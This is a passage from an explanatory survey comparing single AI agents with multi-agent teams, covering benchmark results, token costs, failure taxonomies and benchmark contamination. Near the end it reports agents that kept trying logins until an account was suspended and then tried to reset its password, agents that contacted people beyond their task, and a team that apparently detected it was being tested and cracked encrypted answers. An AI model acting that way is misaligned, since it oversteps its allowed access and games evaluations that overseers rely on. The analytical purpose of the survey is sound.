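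Each agent also came with its own harness, instructions and file tools, so this isn't a clean ablation. The PDF rows are especially hard to interpret because the agents extracted the text with software, which often misread old scans, and never used the model's own vision. Gemini's lower scores may therefore reflect its harness more than any harm from code.

### Actions written as code

An agent can also act by writing code. In a structured call, the model names one tool and fills in its inputs, usually in the JSON data format. A program can instead call several tools, repeat a call for every item in a list, and pass results along without the model reading them. For example, an agent could look up the longitudes of several dozen towns with one loop, while structured calls would need an entry for each town.

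*Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced this format under the name CodeAct and compared it with actions written as JSON or plain text. Across 17 models, success rates with code were up to 20% higher. Developers have since trained newer models extensively on structured calls, so the size of the advantage may have changed.

In Anthropic's more recent test on BrowseComp, letting Claude write code to filter its search results raised accuracy. This suggests that code still helps when an agent has to handle a lot of text, but the test covered only one use of code and did not compare the two formats across a whole task.

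In *OfficeQA Pro*, Claude made about 11,000 tool calls over 133 questions when working from the full collection of PDFs, and 65% of those calls used a structured tool for reading files. GPT-5.4 worked mainly through the shell, with one-line commands that extracted text from many pages at once. It made 57 calls per question to Claude's 82 and finished about 2.4 times as fast, but it answered only 36.1% of the questions correctly, compared with Claude's 48.1%. The two agents differ in far more than their action format, so the accuracy gap can't be attributed to the shell. The speed difference is easier to explain, because a batch command avoids a round trip to the model for every page.

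### Tuned systems, small samples and missing controls

Developers usually build and debug the full system, then remove a part without adjusting the rest. Magentic-One's designers intended agents to be removable without changing the prompts, and the reduced teams ran with the prompts unchanged. A reduced team might recover part of the loss if its developers adjusted it, for instance by telling Coder to open PDFs with a programming library when FileSurfer is missing. The 39% drop is therefore probably an upper estimate of what a well-designed team without FileSurfer would lose.

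Tuning can also inflate the full system's score on the tasks its developers worked with. Fourney and colleagues measured this on WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on simulated websites. Magentic-One completed 35.1% of the tasks they had used for debugging and 30.5% of those they had held back.

These experiments use few tasks, so their scores have wide margins of error. A score of about one third on 165 questions has a 95% margin of roughly ±7 points, about the size of Magentic-One's estimated loss without Coder. On 50 tasks, a score of 60% has a margin of nearly ±14 points. *StagedWorkspace* (2026) gives margins of about 8 points for later scores on OfficeQA Pro, so a 2-point difference between two setups on that benchmark is weak evidence that one is better.

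Comparing the same tasks under both conditions narrows these margins, but individual results still vary a great deal. In *AutoformBench*, Claude Opus 5 solved 211 of 341 tasks in one harness and 218 in another, but the results differed on 33 tasks. Repeated runs would help separate such variation from the effect of a missing tool, but the small-module tests in *SHarP* and the reduced versions in *AutoformBench* had only one run per task.

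Removing an agent takes away its tool along with its separate prompt and context window. When a team loses WebSurfer, the drop in score therefore can't show whether the browser needed an agent of its own. To find out, researchers would have to give the browser to another agent, such as the orchestrator, and rerun the tasks. The delegation result from Gao and colleagues comes closer to answering this, because the main agent kept all its other tools and still scored 8 points below the reference. But the experiment used 50 tasks and ran each one once.

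## Experiments that compare one agent with a team

A developer who wants both browsing and code execution can give both tools to one agent or divide them among several. A fair comparison would give both designs the same model, the same tools and about the same amount of computation, which researchers usually measure in tokens or turns of the agent loop. Few published comparisons meet all these conditions. Most also test something slightly different, such as a team whose agents all search or all have the same tools.

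### A lead agent with parallel searchers

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) reports one of the largest gains for a team. It describes Claude's Research feature, which answers open-ended questions by searching the web and a user's connected documents. A lead agent plans the work and saves the plan outside its context window, because the system truncates the context once it passes 200,000 tokens. The lead agent then creates subagents, typically three to five at once, and should give each one an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear limits on its task.

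The subagents search and evaluate what they find. The lead agent combines their findings and either starts another round or finishes. A citation agent then searches the documents for passages that support the report's claims.

The lead agent waits for every subagent in a round to finish, so it can't redirect one that is searching in the wrong place, and one slow search delays the whole system. Under the effort rules in the lead agent's prompt, a simple fact needs one agent and 3–10 tool calls, a comparison might need two to four subagents with 10–15 calls each, and complex research might need more than ten subagents.

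On Anthropic's internal research evaluation, a team of Claude Sonnet 4 subagents led by Claude Opus 4 did 90.2% better than Opus 4 alone. This is a relative gain, and Anthropic's article doesn't give the underlying scores, so it could mean a rise from 10% to 19% or from 50% to 95%.

One task was to name all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The team divided the work and found the answers, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed. This task suits a team unusually well because an agent can look up one company's board without knowing anything about the others.

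### Teamwork or more tokens

The same article gives a reason to doubt that teamwork itself produced the gain. In Anthropic's data, agents use about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and multi-agent systems use about 15 times as many. A team therefore uses nearly four times as many tokens as a single agent, and the ratio may have been similar in the internal evaluation. A fairer test would let Opus 4 alone use as many tokens as the team, for instance by attempting each question four times and choosing the best-supported answer.

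Anthropic also found that token use alone explained 80% of the variance in performance on BrowseComp. Adding the number of tool calls and the choice of model raised the figure to 95%. Anthropic concludes that teams work mainly because they help apply enough tokens to the problem.

The correlation doesn't prove this, since an agent that has found a promising lead may also search for longer. Even if it's true, the team could still be useful, because one agent's context window fills up with pages it has already read. Subagents may be a practical way to use tokens that a single agent would waste.

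Anthropic found that upgrading from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4 improved results more than doubling Sonnet 3.7's token budget did.

### Five arrangements on six benchmarks

A more controlled comparison comes from Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, which they expanded in 2026 to cover six benchmarks. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in five arrangements:

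- A single agent works alone.
- Independent agents work separately, and a final step joins their outputs without comparing them.
- An orchestrator directs three subagents and combines their results.
- Three peers debate for several rounds.
- A hybrid team has an orchestrator and also lets subagents message each other.

All five had the same tools for each benchmark, so the experiment tests ways of coordinating agents but not whether separating the browser from the interpreter helps. The table gives average success rates for the single agent and the team with an orchestrator.

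| Benchmark | Type of task | Number of tools | One agent | Orchestrated team | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Financial research | 5 | 34.9% | 63.1% | +28.2 |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Hard web searches | 3 | 31.8% | 31.9% | +0.1 |
| WorkBench | Office tasks | 16 | 62.9% | 62.1% | −0.8 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing software | 7 | 52.2% | 50.6% | −1.6 |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line tasks | 2 | 34.4% | 27.8% | −6.6 |
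| PlanCraft | Crafting items in Minecraft | 4 | 56.8% | 28.2% | −28.6 |

Run logs help explain the two extremes. On a finance question, the single agent searched the news, then company filings, and kept exploring one thing at a time without looking at enough of the topic. In the team, one agent covered regulation and news, another covered filings, and a third covered operations. In PlanCraft, a single agent could make a wall in three steps by looking up the recipe, placing the stone and crafting. The team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that everyone could already see, which left one agent to do all the necessary work.

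Peers scored slightly higher than a single agent on web searches (34.7%) and office tasks (66.4%). Independent agents did 35% worse than a single agent on web searches. Under the parallel-search formula, extra searchers help only if something selects the right report, and the last step in the independent arrangement only joined the reports together.

Kim and colleagues say they matched computation across the arrangements, but their settings suggest the teams had more. A single agent could take at most 10 iterations, while an orchestrated team could take up to 45 (five rounds in which three subagents took three iterations each). On average, the single agent used 7.2 turns and the orchestrated team used 27.7.

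Extra computation may therefore explain part of the gain on financial research, as in Anthropic's comparison. It explains the losses less easily, but each subagent had only three iterations per round, which may have been too few for tasks whose steps depend closely on each other.

### Many tools and amplified errors

Kim and colleagues conclude that coordination is a greater burden on tasks with many tools. They base this on a regression, a formula fitted to predict success rates from properties of the model, the task and the team. The coefficient they emphasise, −0.096, measures how the effect of efficiency changes with the number of tools. They define efficiency as the success rate divided by the number of turns relative to a single agent, so a team that matches a single agent's success rate but takes four times as many turns is a quarter as efficient.

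The regression measures every variable in standard deviations. The coefficient means that when the number of tools is one standard deviation higher, an extra standard deviation of efficiency adds 9.6 percentage points less to the predicted success rate.

This is hard to reconcile with the conclusion. Single agents are the most efficient, so if efficiency counts for less on tool-heavy tasks, this term by itself favours teams there. The success rates don't show a penalty that grows with the number of tools either. The orchestrated team lost less than a point with 16 tools, and its two largest losses came with 2 and 4. Another term, which combines the extra turns with the number of tools, has the expected sign but isn't statistically significant.

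Kim and colleagues also used only six benchmarks, each with its own number of tools, so any other difference between the benchmarks could be mistaken for an effect of the number of tools. When they accounted for correlation between results from the same benchmark, the *p*-value of the main coefficient rose from 0.002 to 0.205.

They also report error amplification of 17.2-fold among independent agents, 7.8-fold among peers, 5.1-fold in hybrid teams and 4.4-fold under an orchestrator. These figures are estimates, from the tokens in run logs, of the extra work caused by failures between agents, not of the increase in wrong answers. Across all six benchmarks, independent agents failed 63% of tasks and single agents failed 53%, a ratio of about 1.2.

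The ranking is still plausible, since an orchestrator can reject a bad report before using it. But error amplification by itself did not significantly predict success once the regression accounted for the other variables.

### Specialists against one generalist

*MiroFlow* (Su, Xing and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing a division of tools among agents. In this system, a main agent delegates subtasks to agents equipped for searching, reading web pages or coding. Su, Xing and colleagues compared it with a single agent that did all the work itself, using GPT-5 in both cases and averaging each score over three runs.

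| Benchmark | Questions | One agent | Team | Difference in questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 165 | 74.8% | 71.9% | −5 |
| BrowseComp sample | 200 | 63.9% | 68.3% | +9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam sample | 200 | 40.6% | 42.0% | +3 |

These differences are small for samples of this size. Su and colleagues suggest that the team did worse on GAIA because the steps of its questions depend on each other, so one subagent's mistake can mislead the rest. A single agent keeps track of the whole line of reasoning.

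They also varied the turn limit on GAIA. The team reached its best score at a lower limit than the single agent, but the limit applied to each agent separately, so the team could take more turns in total. Having four GPT-5 agents answer each question and combining their answers raised MiroFlow's usual GAIA score from 71.9% to 74.6%, about what the single agent scored alone.

MiroFlow scored 59.6% on GAIA without any processing of questions or answers, and 73.9% when another model rewrote the final answer in the required format. The gain from this much simpler step is about five times the gap between the team and the single agent, so a comparison of two designs can easily end up measuring which one formats its answers better.

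### An agent with a terminal, and two advisers

*CUAWright* (Lu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) takes the opposite approach and gives one agent a terminal as its only interface. The agent controls a browser by writing code and takes a screenshot only when it needs one. With GPT-5.4, it completed 77.5% of 200 long browsing tasks, compared with 33.5% for an agent that used the same model through a graphical interface. Both are single agents, but the result suggests that a browsing agent can perform much worse if its team reserves code for another agent.

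The researchers then tested whether extra agents would help. They added a planner, which wrote a plan and criteria for success, and a verifier, which checked the work against those criteria. The table shows the results on 105 desktop tasks from the benchmark OSWorld 2.0.

| Model | Design | Partial credit | Fully completed | Median turns | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | One agent | 63.2% | 25.7% | 73 | $10.1 |
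| GPT-5.5 | With planner and verifier | 60.4% | 23.8% | 137 | $9.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | One agent | 67.9% | 27.6% | 101 | $4.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | With planner and verifier | 67.3% | 24.7% | 151 | $5.3 |

Each run was limited to 300 steps across all its agents, so the team and the single agent had the same limit. The team fully completed two or three fewer tasks with each model, a difference that could easily be due to chance. It also took many more turns, although with GPT-5.5 its total cost was slightly lower.

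After reading the logs, Lu and colleagues concluded that the planner often wrote inaccurate criteria and that both models already checked their own work. A separate verifier may have been more useful with older models that didn't check theirs.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Hunt Instead of Wait* that newer models increasingly do without planning and memory modules. Their benchmark, DDR-Bench, gives an agent a database, Python and SQL, and lets it decide what to investigate. It involves no web browsing. With the same minimal harness, average accuracy ranged from 18.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 47.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A developer with a weak model would probably gain more by replacing it than by adding agents.

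### Where a task can be divided

Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When to Use Subagents*, offer an explanation for these mixed results. They represent a run as a graph of steps, with an arrow from an earlier step to a later one if forgetting the earlier step would make the later decision worse. Some arrows are bridges, which means that removing one would split the graph in two. At a bridge, one agent can hand over to another by passing on a single result. Where many arrows run from the first agent's steps to the second's, the second agent needs much of the information the first one has, and a short report will probably omit some of it.

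The researchers built a method called SAIGE that creates a subagent only where it predicts a bridge. They compared it with a single agent and three existing team methods, with at most four agents per team. These are the scores with DeepSeek-V4-Pro:

| Benchmark | Type of task | One agent | Best existing team method | SAIGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal Bench 2.1 | Command-line tasks | 76.7 | 71.5 | 75.5 |
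| NL2Repo | Writing a whole code repository | 48.7 | 47.4 | 49.2 |
| Deep Research Bench II | Research reports | 51.5 | 54.4 | 55.2 |
| AgentIF-OneDay | Everyday tasks | 53.6 | 65.9 | 71.8 |

All three existing methods did worse than the single agent on both coding benchmarks, but two of them did better than it on research and everyday tasks. The pattern was much the same with GPT-5.6 Luna. In the runs, Yuan and colleagues found fewer bridges in coding tasks than in research or everyday tasks.

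The everyday tasks also provide some of the best evidence that a team can outperform a single agent without using more tokens. SAIGE scored 18 points higher than the single agent, though it used 185 million input tokens to the single agent's 189 million and produced about 3 million output tokens to the single agent's 2 million. When the researchers allowed six agents instead of four, SAIGE used 352 million input tokens and its score fell from 71.8 to 64.0. Using more tokens therefore doesn't help if the extra agents have no sensible subtask to do.

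Shorter contexts are a likely cause of SAIGE's advantage. The advantage can't come from parallel search, because the parent agent waits while its subagent works. The results come from the method's own developers, who chose the limit of four agents after pilot experiments. On the research benchmark, SAIGE gained 3.7 points but used nearly three times as many output tokens as the single agent.

A false bridge, where the system divides a task in the wrong place, appears to do more harm than a missed one because a subagent may wait for information that never arrives. If the system misses a real bridge, one agent only has to keep working with a longer context.

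### Parallel calls without subagents

One agent can also do several things at once by requesting many searches or pages in a single turn. This saves tokens because a model reads its whole context again on every turn. Suppose a task requires 40 pages of 1,000 tokens each, and every agent takes a final turn to write its answer. Ignoring instructions and the agents' own writing, the totals are:

| Design | Tokens read in total | Largest context |
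|---|---|---|
| One agent, one page per turn | 820,000 | 40,000 |
| Four subagents with ten pages each, one page per turn | 220,000 | 10,000 |
| One agent, ten pages per turn | 100,000 | 40,000 |

Dividing the pages among four subagents cuts the reading by almost three-quarters. Letting one agent open ten pages at a time cuts it even more and requires no delegation. Subagents can make parallel calls too, which in this example would reduce their total to 40,000 tokens, but each also has to read its own instructions, and the lead agent has to read their reports. Providers often charge less for text that a model has recently processed, so prices would differ less than token counts.

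Parallel calls only help when the agent knows in advance what to request. It could look up 40 birthplaces at once, but it couldn't request a page before opening the one that gives its address. A subagent can open such pages in sequence by itself and return only the result. Parallel calls also leave every page in one context, so they don't help when the pages don't fit in the context window, unless the agent first filters them with code.

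Anthropic's lead agent starts several subagents at the same time, and each subagent calls at least three tools in parallel. Together, the two changes reduced research time by up to 90% for complex queries. Anthropic's article doesn't separate their effects, so parallel tool calls alone might account for much of the improvement.

### The dispute over multi-agent designs

In June 2025, Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, argued against teams in an essay titled *Don't Build Multi-Agents*. Its main objection is that every action involves decisions that an agent doesn't write down. If two subagents build parts of a video game separately, one may draw the scenery in one style while the other draws the characters in another, so the parts don't fit together even if each is fine on its own. Cognition recommended a single agent that keeps the full history of the work, with a model that compresses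 the history when it gets too long.

Anthropic published its article the same month and accepts much of this. It says that teams are a poor fit when all the agents need the same context or their subtasks depend heavily on each other, and that most coding work has fewer parallel subtasks than research. The two companies disagree less than the articles' titles suggest, because Cognition was mainly concerned with agents that change a shared product and Anthropic with agents that gather information. Cognition later adopted an information-gathering subagent, which searches code on behalf of a main agent that makes the edits.

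The experiments by Yuan and colleagues support Cognition's view of coding, but their results on everyday tasks are evidence against applying it to all work. Agents that edit the same file may undo each other's changes, a problem that doesn't arise when they only read the same web page. A team with several browsing agents and only one agent that writes code would be consistent with both arguments.

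Most of these comparisons also use models that were instructed to coordinate but not specially trained for it. Moonshot AI trained its Kimi K2.5 model to create subagents and run them in parallel, a system it calls Agent Swarm. It used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful runs. Such training could teach an orchestrator where to divide a task, so a trained model might do better in a team than these experiments suggest. It might also do better alone, so a fair comparison would need a single agent trained equally thoroughly.

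It's also unclear which agent should have the stronger model. Anthropic's research system gives it to the lead agent. In three pairs of teams that Kim and colleagues tested on BrowseComp-Plus, the team with stronger subagents and a weaker orchestrator scored 2 to 5 points higher than the reverse. The evidence is weak because the test used only 100 questions, but the result makes sense for web research, where subagents do the reading and an orchestrator can't recover a fact they missed.

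### Which tasks suit a team

The clearest predictor of whether a team will do better than one agent is how much the subtasks depend on each other. Looking up the boards of many companies is easy to divide, while crafting an item or repairing a program usually isn't. A developer can estimate this dependence before building a team by listing what each agent would need to know from the others. A subagent can probably do the work if it needs only a name or a number, but one agent should keep the task if the subagent would need most of the conversation so far.

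When the relevant pages fit comfortably into one context window, having a single agent make parallel calls is simpler and often cheaper than using subagents. Subagents become more attractive when each part of the task requires a long search and produces a short answer.

A third predictor is how well a single agent does. Kim and colleagues estimate that adding agents tends to stop helping once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. The rule matched 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench. But the regression term that tests it directly loses statistical significance once the analysis accounts for results from the same benchmark being related. A low starting score doesn't guarantee a gain, and the orchestrated team lost 6.6 points on Terminal-Bench, where single agents averaged 34.4%.

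Three newer models on BrowseComp-Plus fit the general pattern. GPT-5.2 scored 45% alone and 48% in its best team, Gemini 3 Pro rose from 36% to 50%, and Gemini 3 Flash rose from 34% to 48%. Choosing the best of four teams after seeing the scores exaggerates these gains somewhat. The regression predicted that the hybrid team would be best for all three models, but it was best for none, so a developer would still have to test the candidate teams.

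These predictors suggest that a team that browses and runs code will do better if it divides the work by subject rather than by tool. In the question about presidents' birthplaces, the program needs the coordinates in a consistent format, and the agent may have to return to the web after an error message. One agent with both tools can make that correction without explaining the problem to another. If the question covered the birthplaces of every head of government, a developer could assign each region to a subagent with its own browser and interpreter, then have one agent compare the results.

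## What run logs show about failures in ordinary use

A benchmark score measures how often a team of agents fails. To find out why, researchers read the team's run logs, or traces, which record each message, action and result in order. Logs of ordinary runs, with no attacker involved, show many cases of agents repeating searches, skipping checks and accepting false claims from one another.

Reading logs is slow because a single run can involve dozens of model calls, so researchers often have a language model read the logs and label the errors. Because the labels depend on that model's judgement, they are better evidence of which problems are common than of exactly how common they are.

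### Magentic-One's commonest errors

Fourney and colleagues had GPT-4o read the logs of Magentic-One's runs on GAIA, WebArena and AssistantBench, a set of time-consuming questions about real websites. For each run, GPT-4o wrote a post-mortem in which it tried to identify the root cause of the failure, then gave the post-mortem a few labels it made up. Many labels overlapped, so GPT-4o merged similar ones in repeated rounds. The researchers built the list of labels from 200 randomly chosen logs, then applied it to all the logs.

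The most common label was persistent inefficient actions, such as repeating a failed search without changing the query. The second most common was insufficient verification, where the team accepted a result or declared a task complete without checking it. Both were common on all three benchmarks. Agents also ignored useful tools and got lost in menus, especially on WebArena's simulated sites. Faulty code and similar technical mistakes ranked only seventh.

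Magentic-One's stall counter is meant to stop repetition, but it only works if the Orchestrator detects that the team is repeating itself. In some logs, the Orchestrator itself kept assigning the same failed approach.

The automated analysis may have missed some mistakes because the same model, GPT-4o, both ran the agents and judged their logs. One of its ten labels is for tasks completed successfully, and the examples under that label include a data migration and faster backend software, which are hard to match to any of the three benchmarks. GPT-4o may have introduced these errors when it summarised its own summaries. The two most common labels are more believable than the individual examples.

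Fourney and colleagues also saw agents' persistence lead to risky behaviour. When a configuration error prevented agents from logging in to a WebArena site, they kept trying until the site suspended the account, then tried to reset its password. In a few other runs, agents tried to get help from people by posting on social media, emailing textbook authors or drafting a freedom of information request. These attempts failed because the agents lacked the necessary accounts or tools, or because a person stopped them.

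### A taxonomy of team failures

The best-known classification of such failures is MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, which Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, developed by closely analysing 150 traces. A language model then used it to label 1,642 traces from seven systems. MAST has 14 kinds of failure in three groups:

| Group | Share of failures | Examples |
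|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2% | An agent repeats steps or departs from its assigned task |
| Misalignment between agents | 32.3% | An agent ignores another's input or fails to ask for missing information |
| Verification | 23.5% | The team stops too early or approves a wrong result |

One of the paper's diagrams gives different shares, so these figures are approximate. On 15 traces, human annotators agreed with each other with a kappa of 0.88, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The model's agreement with people had a kappa of 0.77. Both values are high, but 15 traces are too few to show whether people agree about the rarer kinds of failure.

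The shares also depend on which systems the researchers chose. Besides Magentic-One, the collection includes several agent teams that write software or solve mathematics problems, so a browsing team may have a different mix of failures. A better design also wouldn't necessarily fix a failure in the system design group. For example, an agent may repeat steps because its model is weak.

Repetition may not be a failure. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST to newer models and reports that Gemini 3 Flash repeated steps in 71% of its successful runs and 59% of its failed ones. Some repetition is probably a normal part of searching, and the same could be true of some of the actions that GPT-4o labelled inefficient in Magentic-One's logs.

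A fixed list of failure types can miss problems specific to one system. *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (2026) introduces AdaMAST, which has a model build a new list from each system's traces. AdaMAST accepts the list only if independent annotators can apply it consistently to other traces from that system. But developers can't easily compare two systems that have different lists.

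### Errors in runs that succeed

Many errors don't determine whether a run succeeds. Huang, Narechania and Sinha (2026), in *MASIF*, studied these smaller errors in 1,828 traces, of which 1,048 came from the MAST collection and 780 from two web research systems. A model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, found at least one such error in 54.3% of successful runs and 75.2% of failed ones. It also labelled what happened after each error:

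| What happened after the error | Share of errors |
|---|---|
| The same agent corrected it | 20.3% |
| The same agent found another way to continue | 14.3% |
| The orchestrator changed course | 9.8% |
| Another agent repaired it | 1.4% |
| Nobody repaired it, and the team carried it forward | 17.6% |
| Minor or unclear outcomes, such as a simple retry | 36.6% |

The agent that hit an error dealt with it about 35% of the time, while the orchestrator or another agent did so about 11% of the time. This is partly because many errors are failed tool calls, which the agent that made the call sees first. Still, the 11% figure is a reason not to rely on other agents to catch an agent's mistakes.

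Successful runs contained 225 of these errors, and the team carried 51 of them forward unrepaired. A correct final answer therefore doesn't show that the rest of a report is correct.

Two people checked Gemini's labels in 45 runs. They both accepted 64 of the 73 errors they both reviewed, but they also found 21 that Gemini had missed. Most of the 1,828 runs used older models, such as GPT-4o, and only 258 succeeded, so current teams of agents may make fewer errors.

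Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, studied debates in which several agents answer the same question and respond to each other over several rounds. Of 500 successful debates, 91.2% contained at least one error. Reasoning errors and errors in using tools or evidence were each about as common in successful debates as in failed ones, but problems with recovering from errors appeared in 94% of failed debates and 37% of successful ones.

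The last comparison is partly circular, since a debate that ends with a wrong answer can't have fully recovered. The effect of better evidence is more informative. On two sets of questions that require facts from several documents, letting agents retrieve documents cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4%. Increasing the team from three agents to seven made no significant difference. But agents sometimes ignored a tool's result, and they were 2.8 times as likely as usual to do so after they had agreed on an answer too early.

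### Finding the step that caused a failure

To fix a team of agents, a developer needs to know which agent went wrong and when. For *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), three experts read logs of failed runs and identified the agent mainly responsible and the step where it made the decisive error. They discussed uncertain cases until they agreed.

*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) used a similar procedure and measured how far its annotators agreed before any discussion. On a scale similar to kappa, agreement was 0.72 for the responsible agent and 0.64 for the decisive step. The final labels were all unanimous, but only after discussion, so a program trained to predict them learns judgements that the annotators negotiated.

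In *MAESTRO* (2026), several models given the same final responses and correct answers also sometimes disagreed about why a run had failed. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026) points out that most automated methods use only the trace, without explicit information about which agents can message each other. That information could help, because an agent can't have passed an error to an agent it couldn't reach.

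Some runs may have no single decisive error. Huang and colleagues tested this by restoring runs at the point where a smaller error occurred, then continuing them with and without a correction. In failed runs of MetaGPT, a software-writing team tested on multiple-choice questions, a correction raised the success rate from 1% to 47%. In failed Magentic-One runs on GAIA, it raised the rate only from 2.7% to 7.6%, and in MrlX, a web research system, the rate fell from 9.5% to 5.8%. The last two differences could be due to chance. Long web tasks probably give a team many more opportunities to fail after one error is corrected.

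When Huang and colleagues continued successful Magentic-One runs without changing anything, only 36.7% ended in the right answer again. The figure for MrlX was 40.2%, even though it searched a fixed collection of documents, so changes on the web can't fully explain the failures. If the same starting point can lead to success or failure, one log is weak evidence that a particular step caused the outcome.

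### Failures in Anthropic's research system

Anthropic reports that in early versions of Claude's Research feature, the lead agent sometimes created 50 subagents for a simple query. Agents also searched endlessly for sources that didn't exist, distracted each other with too many updates, and kept working after they had enough information.

Vague instructions led agents to duplicate each other's searches. In one case, the lead agent told its subagents only to research the semiconductor shortage. One subagent investigated the 2021 shortage of chips for cars, while two others both investigated supply chains in 2025. Anthropic later added detailed task descriptions and effort rules in response to problems like these.

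Users complained that Anthropic's agents had missed obvious information, but until the company recorded full traces, it couldn't tell whether the cause was a bad query, a bad source or a broken tool.

Anthropic also warns that errors compound, so a minor fault can ruin a long run, and starting again is expensive. Its system therefore saves regular checkpoints and resumes from where the error occurred. It also tells an agent when a tool is failing, which Anthropic says works surprisingly well. These measures help with faults that the system can detect, but a checkpoint will also preserve any false figure that an agent has already collected.

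Anthropic's account is based on real use rather than benchmarks that simulate it, but it doesn't include the frequency of any of these failures. It describes early versions of the system, and the company says better prompts fixed or reduced many of the problems.

### A wrong figure in a correct program

Suppose a user asks a team of agents how much a city's population grew between the 2010 and 2020 censuses, and the correct answer is 10%, from 400,000 to 440,000. The web-browsing agent opens a page that lists both counts along with a 2023 estimate of 468,000. It mistakes the estimate for the 2020 count and reports 400,000 and 468,000 to the orchestrator.

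The code-executing agent writes a program that subtracts the first number from the second and divides the result by the first. To test the formula, it checks that growth from 100 to 110 comes out as 10%. The test passes, and the program correctly calculates that 468,000 is 17% more than 400,000. The orchestrator sees a completed search, a passed test and a program that ran without errors, and reports that the city's population grew by 17.0% between the censuses.

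Running a program can show that it executes and passes its tests, but not that its input data is accurate or that the tests check the right thing. The tests are especially likely to miss an error if the same agent wrote both them and the program. An agent that thinks percentage growth is the increase divided by the final population, rather than the initial one, will probably write a test with the same mistake.

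The program could have caught this error if the two numbers had come with more information. The developer could require the web agent to return each figure with its year, type and the line of text it came from. The program could then reject an estimate for 2023 when the task asked for a census count from 2020. The web agent might still mislabel the figure, but a person or another agent could compare the label with the quoted line. Checking the figure against a second source would also help, unless that source had copied the first.

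Real logs contain similar cases. In a MrlX run that Huang and colleagues describe, the browsing agent returned geographically inconsistent claims, and the system accepted them in its later reasoning. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a team whose agents worked in sequence to estimate a probability. The later agents didn't check whether the earlier ones had found any substantial evidence, and the team gave a confident estimate.

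These failures are hard to detect automatically because nothing crashes, so a developer who monitors only error messages would miss them. *MAESTRO* classed 75.17% of the failures in its experiments as silent, meaning that the agents returned a plausible-looking but unusable answer.

### Source quality and citation accuracy

The population report could cite the page correctly and still be wrong, because both figures appear there. A reader would have to open the page and notice the year to catch the error.

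Anthropic grades research reports with a model that applies separate criteria for these problems. Factual accuracy means that the report's claims match its sources, and citation accuracy means that the cited sources match the claims. Source quality means that the agents preferred primary sources to weaker secondary ones. A report that accurately repeats a false page could do well on the first two criteria, so only the third addresses whether the sources are reliable.

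Human testers found that Anthropic's early agents consistently chose content farms over more authoritative but lower-ranked sources, such as academic PDFs and personal blogs. Content farms publish pages mainly to rank highly in search results. Anthropic says that adding guidance on source quality to the prompts helped. Extra subagents with the same model and search engine would probably have chosen similar pages.

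Anthropic's citation agent, which adds sources after the research is done, should catch claims with no support at all. But if the lead agent wrote a claim from memory, the citation agent may find a passage that resembles it and cite it, and the claim will then appear to come from a source that no agent used.

Anthropic's article gives no score for citation accuracy, but the labels in *MASIF* indirectly measure a related problem. Huang and colleagues classed 15.3% of the errors they found as hallucinations, in which an agent invented facts, evidence, source content or the behaviour of a tool. One agent's ranked list included an item that wasn't in the source it had retrieved. Because the figure is a share of errors rather than of citations, it doesn't show how often citations are false.

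### Answers found instead of worked out

An agent with web access can also get a benchmark question right by finding the published answer during the test. This is a form of contamination, which means that the tested system has seen, or can find, material containing the benchmark's questions or answers. Earlier contamination usually happened during training.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes how the company looked for such cases on BrowseComp. It tested a single agent and a team whose orchestrator had no tools except the ability to create subagents, which could search, fetch pages and run code. In March 2026, an improved detection system flagged what Anthropic calls unintended solutions, and the company corrected both scores:

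| | Best single agent | Team |
|---|---|---|
| Original score | 83.97% | 86.81% |
| Cases the improved system flagged | 3 additional cases | 11 cases |
| Share of the 1,266 questions | 0.24% | 0.87% |
| Correction | Marked all 3 wrong | Blocked the leaks and reran the questions, with 8 of 11 still correct |
| Corrected score | 83.73% | 86.57% |

Going by the percentages, the team was almost four times as likely to find an answer this way, but the counts may not be comparable. Although both come from the improved system, Anthropic describes the single agent's three cases as ones the original system had missed, so the original system may already have caught others. Anthropic doesn't describe the team's 11 cases that way.

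The counts are also too small to support a firm conclusion. If both designs were equally prone to unintended solutions, a split at least as uneven as 11 to 3 would occur by chance about 6% of the time. The team and the single agent had different token and context limits, so even a real difference might not come from teamwork.

The corrections also differed, because the team got a second attempt at its flagged questions and the single agent did not. If Anthropic had marked all 11 of the team's flagged answers wrong, the team would have scored 85.9% and led by 2.2 points instead of 2.8. Either way, the cases Anthropic detected had little effect on the scores.

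In two of the team's 1,266 runs, the system inferred that it was being tested and obtained the answers, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test, cracked the encryption*. This doesn't establish how often the same thing would happen on another benchmark, but it shows that benchmark designers can't assume a capable team will work only on the question itself.

Anthropic tried to prevent contamination on Humanity's Last Exam by blocking known sources of answers in the search and fetch tools. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then reviewed every transcript, people checked the ones it flagged, and Anthropic marked the confirmed cases wrong. An improved system later found three more cases, which lowered the score from 53.1% to 53.0%. Blocking and reviewing are useful together, but neither guarantees that a score is free of contamination.

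### Searches that leave traces on public pages

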